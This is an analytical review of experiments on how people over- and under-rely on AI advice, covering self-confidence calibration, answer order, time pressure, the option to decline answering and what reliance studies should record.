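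Researchers could also ask participants now and then how often they think the AI is right when it states 80% confidence. If their estimates became accurate but they still gave up too many right answers, they would be reading the AI's confidence correctly but failing to act on it, and recalibrating the AI might not help much. If their estimates never changed, the problem would be closer to the one Biswas and colleagues describe.

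Even a favourable experimental result might not carry over to a hospital. A doctor may learn the outcome of a scan weeks later, or only when a patient comes back with a fracture that she and the AI both missed. She would then hear about the AI's failures more reliably than its successes, and could come to distrust a perfectly calibrated AI. Whenever the developer updates the system, the AI may also be right more or less often when it reports 80% confidence, so she would have to start learning again.

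## Whether people's confidence in themselves explains the refusal of good advice

Conservatism bias can come from overrating one's own answer or from distrusting the AI. Suppose a doctor is right about 70% of a certain kind of scan but believes she is right about 90%. If an AI that is right about 80% disagrees with her, she will keep her answer, even though she knows how accurate the AI is. Another doctor might correctly judge her own accuracy to be 70% but keep her answer because she thinks the AI is right about only 60%. An experimenter who recorded only their answers would see the same conservatism bias in both.

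Evidence of the AI's track record might persuade the second doctor, but it would not help the first, who needs evidence of her own track record. The first doctor's conservatism is also harder to reduce by calibrating the AI's confidence, because its stated confidence was already accurate and she already believed it.

### Separating the two causes

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment meant to separate the two causes. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw the AI's probability that it was true and a link to a Google search, and gave their own probability on a slider. They learned the right answer after each statement.

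The AI was OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, without internet access. The researchers calibrated its numbers and told participants this. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. In the second, about 2,000 others judged 40 each under five arrangements.

People in the first stage classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by copying the AI. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they clearly added information of their own. But when the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy it. They gave the AI too little weight relative to their own evidence, which either cause could explain.

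The second stage allowed a closer look, because each participant judged eight statements with the AI's assessment and eight knowing only that about 65% of all statements were true. Agarwal and colleagues used the two sets like this:

1. Without the AI, a person's stated probability reflects only their own evidence and the 65% figure. If statements that people rate 90% likely to be true turn out to be true 75% of the time, the evidence behind a 90% rating is really worth 75%.
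2. With the AI, people should have much the same evidence, after an allowance for how much effort they put in. The researchers could therefore match the highest ratings at each AI probability to the strongest evidence, the next highest to the next strongest, and so on.
3. The matching shows how far a rating moves when a person's own evidence gets stronger, and how far it moves when the AI's probability rises. The researchers compared both movements with what Bayes's theorem requires.

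In a simple version of the log-odds equation, the fact-checkers gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own a weight of 1.6, where 1 would be correct for both. Suppose half of all statements are true. A person has evidence that a statement is 65% likely to be true, and the AI has separate evidence that it is 70% likely to be false. She should answer "false". But with the fact-checkers' weights, she treats her own evidence as if it made the statement 73% likely to be true and the AI's as if it made it 66% likely to be false, so she answers "true".

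| | Her evidence for "true" feels like | The AI's evidence for "false" feels like | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights as estimated | 73% | 66% | true |
| Only the AI's weight corrected | 73% | 70% | true |
| Only her own weight corrected | 65% | 66% | false |
| Both corrected | 65% | 70% | false |

The full analysis gave a similar result. Correcting people's response to the AI would have raised their accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, while correcting their response to their own evidence would have raised it by 1.7 points. Perfect Bayesian updating would have raised it by 2.2 points. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in one's own judgment was the main problem. They had not pre-registered this part of the analysis.

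More direct evidence also points to overconfidence. In the first stage, 29% of the statements people rated definitely false were true, and 16% of those they rated definitely true were false. The mismatch was especially large among people who hadn't looked anything up.

But this division between the two causes assumes that the slider shows what people really believe. People may push it further than their beliefs justify, which would inflate both weights by the same factor. If that factor were 1.6, the true weights would be 0.5 for the AI and 1 for themselves, and the whole problem would look like neglect of the AI. The person in the example would still answer "true", because her answer depends only on the ratio of the two weights. Participants could earn more by stating accurate probabilities, which is some evidence, though not conclusive, that their sliders matched their beliefs.

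The same doubt applies to the comparison with radiologists, whose weights were 0.26 for the AI and just under 0.9 for themselves. On those figures, the radiologists weighted their own evidence about right and neglected the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to it. That may be right, or radiologists may just be more careful with probability scales. Both groups gave their own evidence at least twice the weight they gave the AI's, so their behaviour differed less than Agarwal and colleagues' explanation suggests.

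### Less checking when the AI is sure

The fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI rated it as 50% likely to be true. They also used outside sources less. This is close to automation bias in the term's original sense, which referred to cockpits. Checking less isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because a statement that is almost certainly true needs little checking.

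The drop in effort did little harm to the quality of people's own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that seeing the AI's assessment made that evidence 2.7 percentage points less likely to point to the right answer when the AI's probability was below 25%. They found no clear change at higher probabilities. People could therefore look less carefully because of the AI and still give their own evidence too much weight. If a hospital's doctors spend less time on each scan, that doesn't necessarily mean they are deferring to the AI.

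The researchers' remedy avoids both causes by letting the AI decide alone when it is confident and giving people only the uncertain statements. In the second stage, this raised overall accuracy from 72.3% to 74.9%, a slightly larger gain than they estimated perfect Bayesian reasoning would have produced. Showing people the AI's probability for the remaining statements made almost no difference. When a person must make the final decision, the options are to change people's view of the AI or of themselves.

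### Training people to judge themselves

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to change people's confidence in themselves. People guessed whether someone described in American census data earned more than $50,000 a year. In the experiments with an AI, they answered before seeing its advice and rated their confidence in that first answer from 50% to 100%.

The AI was right on 15 of the 20 cases and well calibrated. Its confidence averaged 60% on ten cases, of which it got six right, and 90% on the other ten, of which it got nine right.

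In the first experiment, which involved 94 people and no training, Ma and colleagues calculated the expected calibration error of each person's self-confidence. People with larger errors showed more under-reliance (a correlation of 0.404) and more over-reliance (0.343). These are moderate correlations, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Both positive correlations make sense because the calibration error includes overconfidence and underconfidence. An overconfident person may refuse good advice, while an underconfident person may accept bad advice.

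However, the correlations probably overstate the role of self-confidence. Ma and colleagues count every wrong final decision after right advice as under-reliance, and every wrong final decision after wrong advice as over-reliance, regardless of the person's first answer. Someone who is bad at guessing incomes will make more of both errors. If they feel as sure as everyone else, their confidence will also be badly calibrated. Lack of skill could therefore produce both correlations even if self-confidence had no effect on how people treated advice.

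In a second experiment, 241 people worked without an AI while the researchers tested three kinds of training:

- Some people had to say what might make their answer wrong before they rated their confidence. This improved their calibration, but they found it mentally demanding.
- Others could bet up to ten coins on each answer, which did not measurably improve calibration.
- A third group answered 20 practice questions. After each one, they saw the right answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident, and at the end they saw their accuracy at each level of confidence. This improved calibration without making the task less pleasant.

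People without training rated their self-confidence as more appropriate than people in the first and third groups did, although it was less accurate. So asking people whether they are overconfident is unlikely to reveal who needs help.

The third experiment combined the practice questions with the AI. Of 117 people, 57 received the training. The trained group became better calibrated, and when they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever was more confident. Their under-reliance fell, but their over-reliance did not change reliably.

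Under-reliance may have fallen because people's first answers became more accurate, rather than because people became less conservative. The training included 20 questions with answers, so it also taught people about incomes, which improved their first answers. Suppose someone starts with six wrong answers on the 15 cases where the AI is right, and corrects two of them. Her under-reliance is 4/15, or 27%. After training, she starts with three wrong answers and corrects one. Her under-reliance is now 2/15, or 13%, although she still refuses two thirds of the good advice she needs.

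The other results fit this explanation. Training did not reliably change how often people switched to the AI's answer. Nor did it reliably make them more accurate on the cases where they had initially disagreed with the AI, which is the fairest test of how well they used its advice. The experiment shows that the training improved people's decisions, but not that better self-confidence made them more willing to take good advice.

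Ma and colleagues offer several explanations for the persistent over-reliance. The training improved self-confidence only modestly, and self-confidence is only one of many influences on reliance. Relying on whichever is more confident, the person or the AI, also leads to errors when the AI is wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Trained people made more errors than untrained people in these cases and fewer in the others.

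That last explanation probably accounts for little of the over-reliance. The AI's 75% accuracy suggests that the third experiment used the same mix of cases as the first. If so, the AI's confidence was misleading on seven cases. On six of those, the AI was right but had low confidence, so trained people who trusted their own higher confidence were mostly refusing good advice. The AI gave wrong advice with high confidence on only one case. A simpler explanation is that each person saw only five wrong answers from the AI, which is very few for detecting a change.

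### Self-confidence that drifts towards the AI's

The effect of training a person's self-confidence may not last if working with an AI then changes that confidence. Li and colleagues had 270 people answer three blocks of 40 questions on the same income task. People worked alone in the first and third blocks and with an AI in the second. The AI was right on 80% of its questions and its confidence averaged 80.4%, so it was close to calibrated overall. Participants working alone were right 64% of the time.

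In the second block, people's average self-confidence moved about 0.42 standard deviations closer to the AI's average confidence. They rated their self-confidence on each question before seeing the AI's answer, so their general confidence had shifted, and they weren't only reacting to whether the AI agreed with them. In the third block, without the AI, their self-confidence was still about 0.30 standard deviations closer to the AI's average than at the start, though their accuracy had not changed.

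Half of the participants learned after each question whether they had been right. Their self-confidence also moved towards the AI's confidence, but less than that of participants who got no feedback, and by the third block it was no longer reliably closer to the AI's than at the start. The participants without feedback kept most of their shift.

The effect on a person's calibration depends on their initial confidence. Someone who is right 64% of the time and states 65% confidence becomes overconfident as they drift towards 80%, while someone who started at 95% becomes better calibrated. All participants saw an AI with the same average confidence, so the experiment can't show whether a less confident AI would have lowered people's confidence in themselves. It also had no group that worked without an AI throughout, which would have shown how much self-confidence changes with practice alone.

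If the drift is real, the two causes of conservatism are not independent, and even an honest AI can contribute to both. A doctor who is less accurate than her AI may gradually adopt its level of confidence without matching its accuracy. She would then resist its advice more, even though her opinion of the AI had not changed. Outcome feedback seems to limit this drift, and it also improved self-confidence in Ma and colleagues' training.

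### Who switches and who doesn't

Other experiments have looked more directly at whether confident people refuse advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 master's students to find the missing panel in visual patterns. The students chose an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw the AI's answer.

Students' first answers differed from the AI's on 206 puzzles. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). Students adopted it 81.8% of the time when their confidence was 1 and 35.9% when it was 5. The analysis controlled for whether the AI and the student were right, so having better answers doesn't fully explain why more confident students adopted the AI's answer less often.

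Cohen and colleagues decided on this analysis after the experiment and describe it as exploratory. They also point out that resisting advice is good when the AI is wrong. Their published accuracy figures imply that the AI was right on only 108 of the 206 puzzles, although the students had heard that it was right about 76% of the time, so students with the lowest confidence may well have followed it too often. The result shows that self-confidence affects how much people resist advice, but not that confident people resisted too much.

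*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real rounds. In most of these, they gave an answer, saw a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong, and could then change their answer.

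The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst. The experimenters described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing them. They could therefore distinguish algorithm aversion from a general reluctance to take advice.

People who got none of the five practice rounds right changed their answers more than 25% of the time after advice from an AI, while those who got all five right did so 18% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence. It could just as easily measure skill, but luck seems to have played a large part. The average score was 2.65 out of 5, when guessing would give 2.5, and the scores were only slightly more spread out than guesses would be. High scorers' reluctance to switch may therefore owe more to the encouraging feedback than to ability.

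Whether the AI was described as tested or still in testing mattered mainly to people who had done well in practice. Those with perfect scores switched answers about 20% of the time for a tested AI and 16% for one still in testing, while low scorers treated the two alike. After advice from a tested human analyst, people switched about 24% of the time whatever their practice score. High scorers therefore resisted a tested AI more than a tested human, which suggests some distrust of AI as well as confidence in themselves. But people were not averse to AI in general, since they followed an AI still in testing more readily than a human still in testing.

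These rates include rounds when the adviser agreed with the person, so they understate how often people gave way when it disagreed. They also combine good changes with bad ones. Since the advice was right only half the time, a person who refused all of it would have lost little or nothing.

### Why the AI's calibration still matters

An AI's calibration can still matter when people are overconfident in themselves. Calibration was not enough in the fact-checking experiment, where people with a calibrated AI still did worse than the AI whenever it was fairly confident. But they seem to have taken the AI's stated confidence more or less at face value, and people who do that will be misled by an inaccurate number. A person who overrates herself but trusts the AI's numbers has less protection against an overconfident AI than a person who distrusts all of them.

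When people's self-confidence is more accurate, the AI's confidence also matters more. Someone who follows whichever is more confident, themselves or the AI, needs both confidence levels to be accurate. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend checking the AI's calibration before training its users. Developers can usually recalibrate an AI once for everyone, while training takes time with each person and requires cases with known answers.

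A developer could instead exaggerate the AI's confidence to make up for people's overconfidence. The fact-checkers gave their own evidence twice the weight of the AI's, so the developer would have to double the AI's log odds for the two to count equally. The AI would then display about 84% when its real confidence was 70%. This might work at first, but if people's self-confidence drifts towards the AI's, the exaggeration could increase the overconfidence it was meant to offset, and the developer would have to exaggerate further. Human-aligned calibration, which adjusts the AI's number to the person's stated confidence, would have a milder version of this problem, because a developer would have to refit it as that confidence changed.

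### Varying both kinds of confidence

An experiment could separate these effects by varying the AI's confidence and people's self-confidence independently. The experimenters would give everyone the same questions and AI answers, but randomly assign each person an AI that was calibrated, overconfident or underconfident by the same amount throughout.

Researchers would also randomly assign the training. Everyone would answer the same practice questions and see the right answers, so both groups would learn equally about the task, but only half would see how their self-confidence compared with their accuracy. This would remove the main weakness of Ma and colleagues' experiment, where the trained group also had more practice with known answers.

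In each trial, people would give an answer and rate their confidence in it, see the AI's answer and confidence, and estimate the probability that the AI was right before making a final decision. Someone who refuses good advice despite estimating that probability accurately is overrating herself, while someone who estimates it too low distrusts the AI. The experimenters would count revisions only when the person and the AI initially disagreed, so that they wouldn't mistake better first answers for better use of advice.

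If overrating oneself is the main cause of conservatism, training should help people correct more errors even when the AI is perfectly calibrated. If distrust is the main cause, people should underestimate the AI's accuracy from the start, and training should help little. If both kinds of calibration are necessary, the trained group with the calibrated AI should improve by more than the separate benefits of training and calibration combined. Detecting this combined effect takes about four times as many people as a simple effect of the same size, so groups of 50 or 60 would be far too small.

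A final block without the AI would test whether people's self-confidence drifts toward the AI's. If it does, people who had worked with the overconfident AI should be surer of themselves in that block than people who had worked with the underconfident one, although neither group had become more accurate.

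## How the format of the experiment changes each bias

To count revisions, researchers must have people answer before seeing the AI's advice. Answering first may make people less willing to take the advice, so the procedure could cause some of the conservatism bias these experiments find.

Suppose a doctor looks at a scan, starts to think it shows a fracture, and sees straight away that the AI disagrees. She hasn't settled on an answer yet, so she can easily agree with the AI. If she has already recorded "fracture", agreeing means going back to change it. She may not want to reopen a finished task, and the reasons she found for her answer will still be on her mind. People who start from one value and adjust it usually don't adjust far enough, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

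People in a human-first design anchor on their own answer, whereas those in an advice-first design see the AI's answer with the question and decide once, so they may anchor on the AI's answer instead. We should therefore expect more conservatism bias in human-first experiments and more automation bias in advice-first ones. However, the metrics for both biases require an initial decision, which advice-first experiments don't record.

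Order could also matter without anchoring. A doctor who has to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice may examine the scan more carefully, which would give her better grounds for rejecting bad advice. That would reduce automation bias without making her resist good advice.

### Experiments that compare the two orders

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and said which of 33 possible findings were present. Some saw the AI's answers and confidence along with the X-ray, and others saw them only after making provisional diagnoses.

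The radiologists who gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their diagnosis when it disagreed. This looks like the usual trade-off, with less automation bias and more conservatism. The other radiologists' diagnoses were only marginally better, even though they agreed with the AI more often and it was more accurate than the radiologists, because they also followed its mistakes.

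The order made very little difference for critical or life-threatening findings. Effort may be part of the reason, since a radiologist who had already gone through 33 findings had to return to the form to change one, and that might seem worthwhile only for a serious finding. If so, some of the apparent anchoring was reluctance to do more work.

Earlier experiments with non-experts, which Fogliato and colleagues review, had mixed results. Green and Chen found that answering before seeing the AI's advice slightly improved predictions. Buçinca and colleagues found that it reduced reliance on wrong advice, while an earlier experiment by Fogliato detected no anchoring.

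The order mattered much more in Joaquin's (2023) master's thesis, *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice*. In it, 183 people estimated the chance that a start-up would succeed, using ratings of its leadership, technology, market and competitors. They practised on 18 companies and then judged nine that counted. The AI's estimate was always exactly right, but participants were told it was 80% accurate.

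People without advice were off by an average of 20.7 percentage points. Advice reduced the average error by 38%, to 12.7 points, in the advice-first group, who saw it with the company profile. In the human-first group, who answered before seeing the advice and then revised, it reduced the error by only 10%, to 18.6 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

Joaquin concludes that early advice reduces "conservatism bias", which in the thesis means under-reacting to the company profile, not to the AI's advice. Joaquin takes the term from Edwards, whose idea finance researchers later applied to investors who react too little to news such as earnings reports. People without advice rated weak companies too high and strong ones too low, much as Edwards's subjects under-reacted to draws of poker chips. The AI's advice was supposed to correct this.

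If a company has an 80% chance of success, someone who reads its profile and says 60% is conservative in Joaquin's sense before seeing any AI advice. If she then sees the AI's estimate of 80% and moves only to 62%, she is also conservative towards the advice. Answering first seems to have increased conservatism towards the advice, which left most of the original error in place. The thesis measures both kinds of conservatism by the distance from the right answer, which also counts errors unrelated to conservatism, such as saying 95% for this company.

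Because the AI was never wrong, the experiment couldn't produce automation bias. A group shown the advice first would probably have followed wrong estimates more closely too. Joaquin accepts that whether to show advice early depends on how good the advice is.

Seeing advice before answering sometimes leaves people further from it. Joaquin reviews experiments in which Rader and colleagues (2015) had people guess ages from photographs. People who saw the advice first ended up further from it than those who answered first when it was close to what most people would have guessed on their own, but closer to it when it was extreme. Rader and colleagues think that people who see a number first ask whether the truth is higher or lower, and then move away from that number.

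### Inferring an answer that nobody recorded

*An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022) reports an advice-first experiment in which people showed no automation bias. In the experiment, 132 participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "bicycle". For three quarters of the pictures, they could see an AI's answer and confidence. Some participants had an AI that was less accurate than people, and these participants did better than the AI.

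Tejeda Lemus and colleagues count behaviour as automation bias only if people always choose the AI's answer. Suppose a person working alone would get 60 of 100 pictures right and the AI gets 50 right, with unrelated errors. Only the AI is right on 20 pictures, and only the person is right on 30. If she follows the AI on 18 of the 20 and on 10 of the 30, she finishes with 68 right. She scores higher than the AI, so she shows no automation bias by this definition, even though she abandoned a third of her right answers that the AI contradicted.

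Tejeda Lemus and colleagues proposed a cognitive model to infer when people switch to the AI's answer without asking them to answer first. The model uses the pictures that people classify without the AI to estimate each person's skill and each picture's difficulty. Together these give the chance *p* that the person would have been right alone. If *s* is the chance that the person switches when the AI disagrees, then:

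share right after right advice = p + (1 − p) × s

share right after wrong advice = p × (1 − s)

Researchers can estimate both biases for a group without recording any first answers. Suppose people would get 60% of a set of pictures right without advice. If they get 80% right when the advice is right, they must have switched in half of the cases where they would have been wrong. If they get 45% right when the advice is wrong, they must have given up a quarter of the answers they would have gotten right.

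In the model, *s* depends on the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and which AI the person has, but not on whether the advice is right. The model therefore assumes that, at any given pair of confidence levels, people follow right and wrong advice equally often. It can be used to measure how willing people are to switch, but not to identify people who spot a wrong answer by looking at the picture. It also assumes that people form the same opinion whether or not they can see the AI's answer.

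A further experiment with such pictures checked the model against a human-first group. Sixty people saw the AI's answer with the picture, and 75 others answered first. In both groups, people switched more when they were unsure and the AI was confident, and the model's estimates for the advice-first group resembled the switching in the human-first group. Final accuracy was also similar:

| | AI less accurate than people | AI about as accurate | AI more accurate |
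|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown with the picture | 57% | 62% | 68% |
| Person answers first | 56% | 61% | 65% |

Statistical tests found no evidence that order affected accuracy, but each figure comes from only 20 or 25 people. Both biases can also change while accuracy stays similar. When the AI is about as accurate as the person, following it more often corrects more wrong answers but also changes more right answers to wrong ones, and the two effects roughly cancel out. The largest gap in accuracy is with the most accurate AI, where following it more often would help most, but the gap is only three points and could easily be chance.

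Feedback may be another reason order mattered less here than in Joaquin's experiment. People saw the right answer after every picture, so they could learn how much to trust the AI. Joaquin's participants saw right answers only during practice, before they had any advice.

An advice-first experiment also makes it hard to measure how confident people would have been on their own, because they rate their confidence after seeing advice that may have changed it. In *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making*, Taudien, Fügener and colleagues (2022) had 458 people classify images without advice, with an AI's advice, or with both the advice and the AI's certainty. The results suggest that advice can make people more overconfident in their final decisions, and that showing the AI's certainty reduces this effect. The study did not vary the order of answer and advice.

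### Time pressure

Time pressure might increase automation bias because it leaves people less time to check the AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

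Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, an expert crossed the threshold to the AI's side. Of these changes, 29 corrected a wrong estimate and 38 made a right one wrong. Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%.

The 7% can't be compared with relative self-reliance (RSR) because it is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. RSR uses only the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. If there were 200 such cases, experts gave up their right answer in 19% of them. If there were only 100, they did so in 38%.

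After the two-week gap, experts were unlikely to remember their first estimates, so they had little reason to defend them. But people often give a different estimate when they look at an image again, and no group judged the images twice without the AI. Some of the 38 experts' answers may have crossed the threshold for reasons unrelated to the advice.

Time pressure from a countdown did not change the number of overturned answers, which was 19 out of 280 both with and without it. The average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. Rosbach and colleagues take this to mean that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But with only 19 cases in each condition, the difference of about eight points has a standard error of about six, so it could well be due to chance.

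There is better evidence that experts relied more on the AI when they were hurried. Their average weight on its estimate, measured much like the weight of advice, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. This needn't mean greater bias, because the countdown also raised the experts' average error when they worked alone, from 13.6 to 15.3 points. If the AI's errors were about as large as an unhurried expert's and unrelated to the experts' errors, the best weight on its advice would have risen from 0.50 to 0.56, almost exactly as much as the experts' weight did.

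Across both time conditions, experts' estimates were also about 2.4 points closer to the truth on average with the AI than without it, even though switches across the 25% threshold did more harm than good. An experimenter who recorded only which side of the threshold people chose would have missed this improvement.

### Being allowed to say "I don't know"

Most human-first experiments make people choose an answer even when they have no idea. Suppose 100 such people face a puzzle with five options, and the AI gives a wrong answer. If their guesses are evenly spread, 20 will be right, 20 will match the AI and 60 will be wrong in some other way. If everyone then adopts the AI's answer, the usual metric counts 20 cases of automation bias, although those 20 people were right only by chance. It leaves out the 60 who switched from one wrong answer to another.

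If those people could decline to answer, all 100 might start with "I don't know" and end with a wrong answer. That would be a serious effect of the advice, but it doesn't fit any of the eight reliance patterns.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer. The researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In most of the experiments, people could ask for the AI's advice, and in the last one the advice appeared automatically.

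With no money at stake, people without the AI declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, while those with the AI declined 1% to 6%. In the experiment that measured confidence, having the AI available raised it from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

These were the results of the third in the numbered series, Study 3, for people with no money at stake:

| | Without the AI | With the AI |
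|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 32% | 2% |
| Right | 28% | 11% |
| Wrong | 40% | 87% |

Wrong answers rose by 47 percentage points, 17 from a fall in right answers and 30 from a fall in "I don't know" answers. Counting only the lost right answers would therefore have missed most of the harm. Still, by the equation for wrong advice above, people gave up about 60% of the right answers they would otherwise have given.

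Given what they knew, participants may have been less biased than their results suggest. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the AI can't have been sensible delegation, because its advice was so poor. But participants didn't know that the questions had been picked to make it fail. More capable models often answered most of them correctly, so someone used to those models had some reason to trust the advice.

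Every participant could say "I don't know", so the experiments don't show how much forcing an answer changes either bias. Forcing an answer may well increase conservatism, because people would then have a guess to defend. In the trivia tournaments, teams that had no answer or weren't sure of one nearly always adopted an AI's answer. A proper test would allow only some participants, chosen at random, to decline to answer.

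### Why results from different experiments are hard to compare

Task difficulty changes how many errors each bias can cause. Suppose an AI is right on half of the questions and its errors are unrelated to a person's. When they disagree and one of them is right, the person follows 60% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. The table shows the results over 100 questions of two kinds.

| | Hard questions (person right on 30) | Easy questions (person right on 80) |
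|---|---|---|
| Right answers that meet wrong advice | 15 | 40 |
| Right answers given up | 6 | 16 |
| Wrong answers that meet right advice | 35 | 10 |
| Wrong answers kept | 14 | 4 |

Conservatism does more than twice as much damage as automation bias on the hard questions, while automation bias does four times as much as conservatism on the easy ones. The person treats contrary advice the same way on both, so rates such as RSR stay the same in this example. They would probably change in a real experiment, because people feel surer of their answers to easy questions.

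The AI's error rate, which experimenters often choose, also affects which bias an experiment can detect. Joaquin's experiment could detect only conservatism bias because the AI was always right, while Marcoccia and colleagues could detect only automation bias because theirs was almost always wrong. In the logic puzzles, the advice was right half the time. What participants hear about the AI's accuracy can also be wrong. Joaquin's participants thought the AI was 80% accurate, so some of their reluctance to accept its perfect estimates was reasonable.

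A scripted AI lets researchers control how often each bias can occur, but people may treat its mistakes differently from those of a real system. Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI partly for this reason. Its errors were more realistic, but the researchers couldn't make sure that enough of them crossed the 25% threshold.

Incentives affect both how people use advice and when they should answer. In three of the film experiments, some participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", so they should have answered only when they were more than 50% sure. In Study 3, these payments cut requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and raised right answers among people with the AI from 11% to 16%. Paid participants with the AI still declined only 8% of the questions and lost an average of six cents per question, while those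 without it lost about half a cent. When there is no penalty for a wrong answer, guessing is never worse than declining, so answering when unsure might be careless in one experiment and sensible in another.

Feedback makes comparisons even harder. The people sorting pictures learned the right answer almost 200 times while using one AI, whereas the people identifying cities in the earlier calibration experiment judged 30 photographs without feedback. If the picture-sorters relied on their AI more appropriately, the reason could be the feedback, the order, the task or more practice.

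### What an experiment needs to record

To count helpful and harmful revisions, researchers need these records from every trial:

- The initial decision, the AI's answer, the final decision and the correct answer, as the actual options or numbers. Recording only "right" or "wrong" would hide switches between wrong answers.
- Any "I don't know", before or after the advice, as a separate response.

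To compare revisions with what the evidence justified, they also need:

- The probability the person gives to each possible answer, before and after the advice.
- The AI's stated confidence, and how often the AI is right at that level on similar questions.
- How often the person is right at each level of self-confidence, and how far the person's errors overlap with the AI's.
- What the person knew about the AI, including any stated accuracy and earlier feedback.
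- The cost of each kind of error, any time limit and the time the person took.

Researchers should report how many trials fell into each reliance pattern, so that others can calculate how often each bias occurred in the trials where it was possible.

To measure the effect of the procedure, researchers need to randomly assign people to three groups that answer the same questions. The first group answers, sees the advice and answers again. The second answers twice without advice, which shows how often people change their answers anyway. The third sees the advice with the question and answers once. If the third group's answers are correct more often than the first group's final answers when the advice is correct, but less often when the advice is wrong, then answering before seeing the advice reduces automation bias but increases conservatism bias.
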